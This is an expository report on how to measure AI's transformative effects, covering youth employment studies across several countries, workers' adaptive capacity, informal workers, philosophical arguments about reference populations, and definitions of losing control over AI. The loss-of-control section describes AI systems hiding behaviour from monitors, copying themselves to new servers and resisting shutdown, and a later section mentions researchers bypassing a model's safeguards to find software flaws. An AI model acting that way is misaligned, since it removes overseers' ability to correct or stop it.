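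Several patterns suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap kept widening long after US interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing occupations. They also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly have Claude do the work for them, and was flat or rising where users mainly have Claude help them do it. High interest rates would not obviously produce that difference.

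Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller number is the better estimate if jobs for graduates weakened for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are particularly good at applying knowledge that universities teach, and if that is why graduates' jobs weakened, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

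Occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic. Since mid-2020, young people's employment in them has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, but the first 13 points only reversed that boom. Remote work is another possible cause. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in payroll data.

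ADP's clients may not represent the country either, since the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a national survey by the Census Bureau, it was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research by the three economists, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey account for part of the discrepancy.

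Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not treat their figures as estimates of AI's effect. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to it, given which occupations declined and for how long. The size of the reduction nationally is much less certain, and 19% is closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

### France, Sweden and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar change in hiring in France. Their analysis, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), found that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hires of young people more in occupations whose tasks generative AI could most easily perform or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the age range as 21 to 29 and the loss as 75,000 permanent contracts a year, equivalent to roughly 0.3% of employees in France. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail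 sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%.

Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This is compatible with the fall in hiring because fewer employees were leaving. A firm of 100 people that usually replaces twelve leavers a year can stay the same size by hiring eight if only eight leave. The employees who keep their jobs benefit, but people looking for work have four fewer openings.

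One of the two French results compares occupations, and the other compares firms. Firms that adopt AI early may be growing for other reasons, which could hide a loss of jobs. But a general shortage of openings could hurt young people even if AI had no effect. That shortage alone would not explain why hiring fell more in the exposed occupations, though the weak economy might also have hit those occupations harder. According to Journal du Net, jobs people can do remotely are easier to automate, so the effects of AI and remote work may be hard to separate in France too.

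Programming helps test whether a weak economy explains the job losses. Writing for Insee, the French statistics office, Adjerad and Vermersch (2026) report that employment in computer programming has declined over two years in both France and the United States, mainly among young entrants, while the industry's output has risen. If falling demand for software were the main cause, output should have fallen too. Automation would produce this pattern, but firms that had hired too many people could also increase output with fewer workers for a while.

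Sweden's official registers cover the entire workforce, so findings based on them don't depend on a representative sample. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that researchers used the registers to compare jobs at the same employer from 2019 to June 2025, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. Comparing jobs within a firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally, such as the loss of a large customer. Magnus Lodefalk of Örebro University, one of the researchers, thinks generative AI explains part of the drop in young people's employment but links the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to the economy.

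The Swedish figure is about a third of the American one. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish data end a year earlier and the American shortfall was not calculated by comparing jobs within firms. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did compare jobs within firms, the results pointed in the same direction but were less precise and varied with the choice of firms.

Canada is the main counterexample. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). If firms are hiring fewer young accountants and fewer young kitchen staff, the cause most likely affects both, as slower growth would.

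Even this comparison could miss an effect, because a slump could reduce youth hiring in restaurants and shops while AI reduced it in offices, and the two declines would look like one. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment in Canada grew in both high-exposure and low-exposure jobs, but more slowly for younger and less educated workers. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little evidence of a large effect, but some signs that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

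Evidence from elsewhere is closer to the American and French results. Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs* quotes an Irish government report, which found that employers were adjusting mainly through hiring and displacing few existing workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes similar effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom. This agreement between countries makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does less to rule out a shared cause other than AI, since most of these countries went through the pandemic, rising interest rates and a shift to remote work at about the same time.

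### Exposed workers who would struggle to recover

A small loss of jobs can do more lasting harm than a large one if the workers affected have no savings and few alternatives. To measure this vulnerability, the economists Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity. For each occupation, it combines workers' savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other jobs and how many employers are likely to be nearby. Manning and Aguirre then compared the index with each occupation's exposure to AI.

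Two hypothetical workers have jobs that are equally exposed to AI. One is a 32-year-old financial analyst in Chicago with a year's salary in the bank, and the other is a 58-year-old records clerk in a small town with enough savings for three weeks. An exposure measure would give their jobs the same score, but if both lost them, the analyst would have far more time to find work and many more places to apply.

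Exposed workers generally have above-average adaptive capacity. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Manning and Aguirre count 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that combine high exposure with low capacity, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. An earlier version of the research, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, put this last group at 7.2 million.

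If a fifth of the 6.1 million lost their jobs, total employment would fall by about 0.8%. The same number of job losses among financial analysts and software engineers would reduce the total equally but probably increase poverty much less. Brookings adds that many of these workers have little say in how their employers use AI, which employment figures do not capture. Its earlier research found that the more exposed a job is to AI, the less likely the person doing it is to belong to a union.

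The index describes occupations, so it will be wrong about a clerk with rich parents or an analyst with large debts. It is also a prediction of how people would cope, not a study of people who have lost jobs to AI. Older telephone operators fared worst, which supports including age. But youth raises a worker's score, and someone who has never had a job has no occupation to score. The group hit first according to payroll data, young people seeking office work, is therefore largely different from the group rated most vulnerable by the index.

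### Call centres and software firms in the Philippines and India

In countries that sell office work to foreign clients, the exposed group can be a larger part of the economy. The Philippine industry association for call centres and other outsourced services counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024 and expected about 1.9 million by the end of 2025. That is almost 4% of the country's employment, and the industry's revenue is equivalent to about 8% of the country's GDP. If the industry lost a fifth of its jobs, Philippine employment would fall by about 0.8%, twice as much as in the example of a group with 2% of jobs.

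India's technology industry employs more people, but they make up a smaller share of a much larger workforce. Nasscom, its trade association, put employment at about 5.8 million in early 2025 and 5.95 million a year later, or roughly 1% of all Indian workers. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the industry's largest company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch, not to productivity gains from AI. The company's headcount fell by almost 20,000 in the following quarter, while employment across the industry kept growing.

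These totals show no sign of mass displacement by early 2026. But they are estimates by organisations that promote their industries, and they do not track workers by age as ADP's records do. Hiring for the simplest jobs could fall while more skilled employment grows. Call-centre employees also change jobs often, so a company can shrink considerably in a year by not replacing people who leave. A count of layoffs attributed to AI would not include those lost jobs.

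There is better evidence on how AI changes the work itself. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The employer introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats, at different times for different agents. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30%, and the most experienced gained little.

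Higher productivity could mean either more jobs or fewer. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, a centre that needed 100 agents would need only 87 after a 15% gain. If lower costs attracted 15% more business, it would still need all 100. The study's assistant was an early system that advised human agents. Today's systems can handle many conversations without one, so beginners' gains in the study do not show that companies will keep hiring them.

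When a foreign client automates work it used to send to the Philippines, the lost jobs do not appear in the client country's employment figures, and Philippine figures show only a weaker industry. To attribute the loss to AI, researchers would need to link each client's use of AI to its suppliers' hiring. Without such links, steady employment totals in Manila or Bengaluru are weak evidence that AI has displaced nobody there.

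### Losing income without losing a job

Payroll data cover almost none of the world's informal workers, who have no registered employer or business and make up nearly six in ten of all workers. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) propose that AI could harm these people without replacing them. They hypothesise that AI systems will increasingly decide who gets credit, contracts and insurance, and will favour people with standard digital records.

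They call a person economically invisible when such systems cannot reliably observe or check their identity, transactions, risk or the quality of their work. A person whose records the systems can read is "machine-legible". Suppose a tailor sells school uniforms to a shop and keeps her accounts in a notebook. If the shop starts ordering through an AI purchasing system that accepts only suppliers with digital invoices, she loses the contract even though no machine can sew the uniforms more cheaply. A lender's system then refuses her a loan because she has no recent sales on record. She needs the loan to expand, but she cannot become eligible until she has more sales on record.

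A labour-force survey would still count the tailor as employed, since she continues to sew for neighbours. Her hours might not change much, but she would have less income, less access to credit and fewer buyers willing to deal with her. Lechuga López and Lara expect this kind of exclusion to reach many informal workers before automation does, because replacing physical work would require cheap and reliable robots. They also expect well-connected people in the same countries to remain part of the global economy, so national income could rise while the tailor's fell.

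The argument is coherent, but nobody has tested it much. Lechuga López and Lara illustrate it with differences between countries in income, corruption and population, which do not show that an AI system has excluded anyone. Many informal workers could not get bank loans before AI, so their lack of one today is not evidence of a new harm. Digital lending has sometimes widened access to credit. In Kenya, M-Shwari has used phone and mobile-money records since 2012 to offer small loans, including to many borrowers without a formal credit history, though this does little for people who deal only in cash.

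Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing places that adopted AI at different times, much as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone exchanges. If a lender introduced AI decisions in some districts before others, researchers could compare how informal borrowers' loans and incomes changed in each. They could do the same with companies that automate their purchasing one region at a time. Until someone collects such evidence, the hypothesis does not establish that AI has already cut informal workers off, but it is a reason to measure income and access to credit alongside jobs.

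### What each level can tell a government

Group figures are the best source of early warning, provided they include hiring. Anyone whose milestone was a 15% shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs could have declared it passed in the United States in July 2025. National employment had still shown no lasting fall by December 2026, which matters for any rule that takes effect at a set unemployment rate. But an early announcement would have relied on one company's payroll data, and the cause of the shortfall was uncertain. Small groups also produce false alarms, since anyone who examines a hundred of them will find a few in decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the government's monthly household survey too noisy to track young workers by occupation.

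National totals are better for judging the size of the problem. They include the graduate who found another job and the electrician who works on a data centre, so they show how far gains elsewhere have offset a group's losses. A finance ministry needs them to estimate tax revenue and the cost of unemployment benefits. By this standard, displacement was still small in late 2026, though it may grow. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

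To find out who needs help, a government has to follow individuals and look at more than whether they have a job. Employment records can show that fewer 23-year-olds are becoming programmers, but not which of those who missed out have found something nearly as good. Older clerks may still have their jobs, but they have the least adaptive capacity, meaning they would struggle most if they lost them. The two groups also need different help. A graduate may need only a first employer willing to train her, while a clerk of 58 may need an income until she can draw a pension.

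## When control is lost, who has lost it?

People can lose control one country or group at a time, just as growth and employment can differ between countries and groups. Some could lose it to other people who still control AI. Everyone would lose control together only in the most extreme case, where AI systems with worldwide reach escape everyone's control for good.

### Three ways to lose control

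The most prominent definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Under this definition, control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that where regaining control is impossible, the loss would last indefinitely but would not always end in extinction.

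The word "anyone's" makes the definition depend on the position of the best-placed person in the world rather than the worst off. If one president or chief executive could still stop the systems, control would not be lost, even if eight billion other people had no say.

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on AI systems that actively evade control. Such a system might hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it, copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. It would need the ability and the tendency to do these things, and access to places where it could cause serious harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough, although the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November, according to the evaluation group METR, that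 length was doubling about every 3.6 months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, describes AI systems using limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios, but does not treat this as evidence that they could cause a full loss of control.

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. Kulveit and co-authors (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff offices and armies, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people some influence even where they have few formal rights. If machines did the work and produced the income that governments taxed, institutions could ignore people with few consequences for themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2025 paper's description of the result, in which people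 are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Each step towards that result might be sensible. A city that lets an AI system assess property taxes saves money, and in the first year it could rehire its assessors if the system failed. After twenty years, there might be nobody at city hall who knows how to do the job.

Oil states offer a partial test of the theory, because their governments can also raise money without relying much on people's work. In Equatorial Guinea most people stayed poor despite the oil boom. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and its voters kept a say in how governments used the income. People can therefore lose economic importance without losing their influence, but the loss is dangerous where institutions are weak. Direct evidence about AI is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the idea that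 many small losses of autonomy could add up to a much larger social change as highly speculative, and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring it.

In the remaining case, AI systems follow instructions, but only from a few people. A government might use AI to watch its opponents so closely that they could never organise. A dissident would be as unable to stop those systems as she would be if nobody controlled them. She might have a better chance of regaining control, though, because rulers die, quarrel and sometimes change their minds.

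Definitions differ on which of these cases count.

| Case | Who still has control | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Singapore Consensus* | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that nobody can stop | Nobody | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Gradual disempowerment | Eventually nobody | Treated separately, as "passive" loss of control | Counts | Counts |
| A few people control AI | Those few | Does not count | Does not count | Counts for the people without a say |

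Chin and colleagues count the most cases as loss of control because they define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, one group can lose control while another keeps it. They mention Dutch benefit applicants whom an AI system wrongly flagged for fraud. Officials could have switched the system off at any time, but many of the families it flagged lost control of their finances.

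The definition helps identify who has been harmed, but it is too broad to serve as a milestone by itself. A flood or a factory closure can also stop people from achieving their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have long been possible. Using the definition to date a transformation would require a threshold, such as a minimum number of people affected or duration.

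### Would everyone lose control at once?

The argument that this milestone is global by nature starts from the word "anyone's". If AI systems are outside anyone's control, they are outside everyone's. Wherever they started, they would threaten everyone, and no country could escape or recover by itself. Every group would therefore have lost control, so there would be no reason to ask whose control to measure.

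The starting point is true by definition, but the definition also depends on the cost of regaining control, which can be trivial for one country and ruinous for another. Suppose an AI system has taken over the software that runs a country's banks, and writing a safe replacement would cost $2 billion regardless of the country's size. That is less than 0.01% of annual output in the United States but more than a tenth of Rwanda's. Rwanda might find the cost extreme, while the United States would barely notice it. If the system ran in another country's data centres, Rwanda might also be unable to switch it off.

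The claim that everyone would be under threat holds for extinction, and for a system that could spread through infrastructure around the world. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scenarios experts discuss vary in how severe and widespread their effects would be. Those effects depend largely on how important the equipment connected to an AI system is and what the system has permission to do. An AI system confined to one country's power grid could be outside anyone's control and still do little harm elsewhere. Rich countries could well be the first to suffer such a loss of control, because they are likely to connect AI to critical services earlier.

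In many cases, groups could also regain control separately. A country that kept paper records and trained staff could disconnect a failing system sooner than one that had kept neither. This would not help against AI that could defeat every attempt to regain control anywhere in the world. For such AI, the whole argument works, and measuring the world or the worst-affected group would give the same date. By then, however, nobody could do much with the answer. Useful warnings would have to come from smaller losses of control, which could be local.

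### Losing control before growth speeds up

The need for earlier warning also leads Daniel Kokotajlo to reject gross world product as a milestone. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that forecasters should focus on the point of no return, which he defines as the day "we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". He thinks this could well happen years before economic growth speeds up. He does not specify who "we" are, although people in different countries could lose that ability at different times.

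Faster growth and the point of no return would both follow from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and take different lengths of time. Kokotajlo suggests reasons why the point of no return could come first. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for an AI adviser, but at that price it would be far too expensive to replace office workers. Speeding up the world economy would also require new products, factories and chip plants, which could take longer than a political or military takeover. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in about two years.

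An AI system with harmful goals might take over without a war, just by persuading officials to ignore the few people calling for stronger safeguards. A company or government could produce a similar result by using AI with no goals of its own to win arguments about safety. If rival states kept their best AI for themselves, that AI could become more capable without adding much to world output.

One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take power, so economic effects should appear first. Forethought makes the related argument that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems somewhat weaker than the most dangerous ones would probably already be changing the world. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not speed up until AI had automated, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI might also be able to cause a point of no return.

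Kokotajlo's case that the point of no return could come before faster growth is convincing. By late 2026 AI had advanced enormously in mathematics and programming without a comparable jump in world output, so ability and growth can clearly diverge. It is much harder to say how likely that order is, and he accepts that the point of no return could instead coincide with faster growth or come years later. He also agrees that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output. Investors can react to what they expect AI to do, so this value can rise long before growth does.

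### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and controlled or pressured many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. But growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. In his view, it was already fairly clear by 1700 that Europeans would dominate the world, and other peoples could do little to change that.

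The example fits central Mexico and Peru well, but it exaggerates European power elsewhere. In 1700 Indigenous nations still held most of the interior of North America, despite what European maps showed. The Mughal Empire had defeated the English East India Company in a war that ended in 1690. In 1698 Omani forces drove the Portuguese out of their fort at Mombasa. Europeans were strong at sea, but few people in 1700 could have predicted that Britain would rule India.

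Technology was also only part of the reason for the early conquests. Cortés had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox swept through the Mexica (Aztec) capital before it fell in 1521. AI systems might also gain human allies, but would not necessarily have an advantage comparable to smallpox.

Kokotajlo himself calls the comparison far from perfect and warns against relying on it heavily. He is unsure what in colonial history corresponds to an alignment failure, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also accepts that people could find other cases that seem just as relevant. The internet might even be the modern counterpart of the sailing ship, in which case a similar process could already be under way.

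Another mismatch, which matters more for the choice of vantage point, is that colonial conquest transferred control from some humans to others, and did so at very different times in different places. The Mexica lost their capital in 1521 and the Inca lost theirs in 1533. Britain gained power over Bengal after 1757, European states took most of Africa only after 1880, and no European power ever colonised Japan. The precedent therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that control can change hands before growth speeds up, but it counts against the idea that everyone loses control together. It is a closer match for a future in which a few states control AI than for one in which nobody does.

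Most colonies eventually became independent, many after centuries of foreign rule and enormous loss of life. Independence did not bring back the dead or many of the institutions that colonial rule had destroyed. Still, many colonised peoples did regain political control, so declaring a point of no return in 1700 would have been premature for them.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A modern country can lose access to important technology without being conquered. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public AI model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this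 was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including those in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, though its other models remained available.

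A selected group of American organisations regained access first, after the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to them on 26 June. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 access for other partners in the United States and abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after its withdrawal.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that it then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but it publicly named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check its finding about them.

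*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, describes the episode as a suspension of access for non-US users. This was the order's purpose, but the withdrawal affected Americans too. The council saw the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued against interpreting it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. The two views are compatible, because a country can depend on a foreign service even if nobody intends to use that dependence against it.

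There was less agreement about what to do. The news site The Decoder reported that some European researchers wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with a company would offer little protection against an order from that company's government. A trade agreement between governments might work better if the United States kept to it.

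Proposals in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, included a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Each of the largest American data-centre operators spends far more than that in a year. The fund could pay for models that meet many of India's needs, but probably not for one that matches the world's best. Others wanted to use open-source and Chinese models, although relying on a Chinese company's online service would only replace one foreign supplier with another.

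### Access, autonomy and human control

Losing access to a model, losing national autonomy and losing human control of AI can each happen without the others. American users lost access to Fable 5 in June, but their government lost no autonomy. Most other governments probably lost little, since the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and people could use other models.

A country could also lose autonomy while keeping full access to AI. Suppose its tax offices and hospitals run on a foreign model, and the supplier's government hints that it might cut them off. If the country then abandons a planned tax on foreign technology companies, it has given up a policy its voters wanted, even though every system still works. This loss would not appear in outage records. A better measure of dependence would be how long essential services could run without the foreign model and how much replacing it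 would cost.

Human control of AI, in the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, worked very well in June. A letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon took both models out of use worldwide by that night. But the people who made that decision answered to only one country. Bove (2026) reports that when access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers usually use that word to mean that a system follows the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Lutnick's use of it covered a much narrower group than the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered the model.

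Protecting one kind of control can weaken another. A country that downloads an open model no longer has to fear that a foreign supplier will cut off its access, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall every copy. If a few companies host all the best models, governments can stop a dangerous one more easily, but most countries have no say in the decision. Countries could reduce this conflict by sharing authority over shutdowns, though that might slow an urgent response.

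Dependence could also contribute to a wider loss of human control. A country that could not run its hospitals without an AI system would hesitate to disconnect it, even after signs that it was misbehaving. Countries that feared being cut off might rush to build their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition can push developers and users of AI to spend less on safeguards.

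Poorer countries have reason to worry about all of these losses. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discuss six dangers. They expect AI that matches or surpasses people at economically valuable work to weaken economies built on cheap labour and make armed conflicts more destructive. It could also help repressive governments stay in power, expose people to manipulation and further marginalise local cultures. Finally, developers could fail to make AI act on good values, with consequences as severe as human extinction.

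Myanmar shows how a country can suffer from technology it has little power to change. Abungu and colleagues report that less than 1% of its people used the internet in 2011 and about 44% did by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Facebook, the dominant platform, was run from California. For years it had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and people in Myanmar could not make it hire more, though they could report posts.

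This evidence concerns social media and does not show that more capable AI would have the same effects. Much of Abungu and colleagues' case rests on forecasts based on weaknesses that poorer countries already have, such as frequent conflicts and fragile institutions. Those weaknesses are still good reason to expect uneven harm, though the danger of extinction does not depend on them. Abungu and colleagues conclude that general concern about AI is not enough, and that everyone who cares about people in these countries should try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems. If AI escaped everyone's control, people in Nairobi could lose as much as people in San Francisco, although Kenya would have had far less influence over the decisions that led to it.

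## Should the world, the nation or the worst-affected group be the measure?

Philosophers have offered serious arguments for all three answers, most of them long before anyone applied them to AI. Because these arguments are about what people owe one another, they are more useful for deciding whose losses call for a response than for dating when AI became transformative.

### A billion small gains and 100,000 large losses

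Suppose everyone in the world earns $10,000 a year. AI then raises the incomes of a billion people by 1%, but 100,000 others lose their livelihoods, find only occasional work and earn $2,000 a year. The winners gain $100 each, or $100 billion a year in total, while the losers lose $8,000 each, or $800 million in total. The winners therefore gain 125 times as much as the losers lose, and could replace the lost income in full if each gave up 80 cents a year.

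This is a disaster for the losers but a tiny change for the world, whose total income rises by only about 0.12%. The arguments below are mainly about whether the change is acceptable, which is a separate question from whether it is large enough to call transformative.

### The argument for the world

1. What matters morally is how individual people fare, and nations matter only because of the people in them.
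2. Every person counts, and counts equally.
3. Where people live does not change how much they count.
4. A milestone for transformative AI should reflect how much AI has changed the lives that matter.
5. The reference population should therefore be everyone in the world.

In *Cosmopolitanism*, a survey of such views, Pogge writes that all moral cosmopolitans share the claims about individuals and equality. They also hold that these claims bind everyone, so a person in Oslo cannot dismiss a loss in Lagos as another country's concern.

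The best-known defence of the claim about place is Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders* (2004), he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had disputed this about distance itself, though distance can make it harder to be sure that help will work. Favouring compatriots is different from favouring people nearby. A San Diegan who puts compatriots first will favour someone in Boston, more than 2,000 miles away, over someone in Tijuana, about 20 miles away.

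John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their own place in it. He thought they would accept economic inequalities only where these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. He applied it within a single society, which he saw as a scheme of cooperation whose members need fair terms for sharing what they produce. In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) replied that trade, investment and international institutions already spread the benefits and burdens of cooperation across borders, so the veil should hide people's nationality too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* reports a related charge, that Rawls was inconsistent to stop at the border when the state a person is born in is also a matter of luck.

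Beitz's argument requires only that economic relations create benefits and burdens that would not exist if countries were self-sufficient, so he did not have to prove that trade harms poor countries. AI creates such benefits and burdens when, for example, a firm in London uses it to replace a call centre in Manila.

The argument does not lead to gross world product as the measure, however. Beitz's global principle concerns the world's least advantaged people, and their position can get worse while the world total rises. The total is impartial in a formal sense, because swapping a banker's income with a farmer's would leave it unchanged. But a 1% raise for one person on $100,000 adds as much to it as a 1% raise for a hundred people on $1,000. Deciding to count everyone therefore does not determine how to combine their incomes into one measure.

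The step from equal worth to an equal place in the measure is the most open to attack. Parents may favour their own children without thinking other children worth less. Steinhoff points out in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* that even Pogge calls it a "non-starter" to say that each person owes every other equal respect and concern. Pogge asks instead that social institutions take equal account of everyone, and Steinhoff argues that this fails for much the same reasons. But a researcher describing what AI has done to the world has no special relationship to honour, as a parent does when she feeds her own child first. The step is therefore fairly safe for descriptions of the world, but less safe for governments, which do have special relationships with the people they govern.

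### The argument for the nation

1. People who live under the same state owe one another fair shares of what its institutions produce, and they owe outsiders less.
2. States can tax the winners, regulate the technology and compensate the losers, and no world body can do this on a comparable scale.
3. A milestone should track the people to whom those able to respond owe a response.
4. Each state should therefore measure AI's effects on its own residents.

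The claim about shared institutions comes from Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*. In his view, citizens can demand a justification for the inequalities their state's laws produce because the state forces those laws on them and also acts in their name, which makes them partly responsible for the laws. In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, he describes citizens as "fellow participants in a collective enterprise of coercively imposed legal and political institutions". Since no world government acts in everyone's name, Nagel thinks duties across borders are humanitarian duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights.

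The political philosopher David Miller gives a different reason in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He argues that because nations govern themselves, their members share responsibility for the results, though everyone in the world has a right to a basic minimum. On this view, a country that spent its AI revenues on schools would not owe compensation to one that spent its own on stadiums. The argument is much less convincing when a country had little choice, for example because it had to buy its AI from a single foreign supplier.

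If duties of equality depend on citizens' part in making the rules, as Nagel holds, the case for equality might be weaker under a dictatorship than in a democracy. Notes for the Pomona College course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) call that a perverse result. The Mises Review objects that Nagel has not shown why people should set up such coercive institutions at all. In a master's thesis, Mraz (2010) argues that the reasons Nagel accepts for having states also support a global authority, to which duties of equality would then apply.

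Foreign users of Fable 5 had no part in the US government's order of June 2026, but they had to live with it. By Nagel's reasoning, the government owed them less of a justification than it owed Americans, because it did not claim to act on foreigners' behalf, though many people would conclude that it owed them more.

Even if Nagel is right about what states owe, the argument still depends on its weakest premise, that a state should measure AI's effects only on the people it is responsible for. A government could compensate only its own residents and still record what its companies' AI systems do abroad. That record would be useful even on Nagel's view, since a foreign worker who loses her livelihood may need the humanitarian help that he thinks every country owes.

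### The argument for the worst-affected group

1. A change is acceptable only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People can object only on their own behalf, so many small gains do not add up to outweigh one person's large loss.
3. The strongest objection usually comes from someone in the group that loses most.
4. A milestone should mark the point at which a change needs a justification.
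5. The milestone should therefore follow the worst-affected group.

This way of testing principles comes from Scanlon's *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). He compares an arrangement that gives the highest average well-being but leaves a few "Losers" extremely badly off with a more equal one under which nobody does nearly so badly. The higher average does not settle the choice between them, since it might come from a great many people doing very slightly better.

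Scanlon therefore compares individuals. The Losers have a strong objection if their position is very bad in absolute terms, not just worse than everyone else's, and the alternative would make it much better. The objection weakens the more others would have to give up relative to what the Losers would gain.

### The worst off are not always the worst affected

Rawls's difference principle concerns the people who have least, and they may have lost nothing, so it doesn't support the same conclusion, though it can seem to. Rawls defines the least advantaged as those with the lowest lifetime prospects under a given set of institutions, so they might be different people under different institutions.

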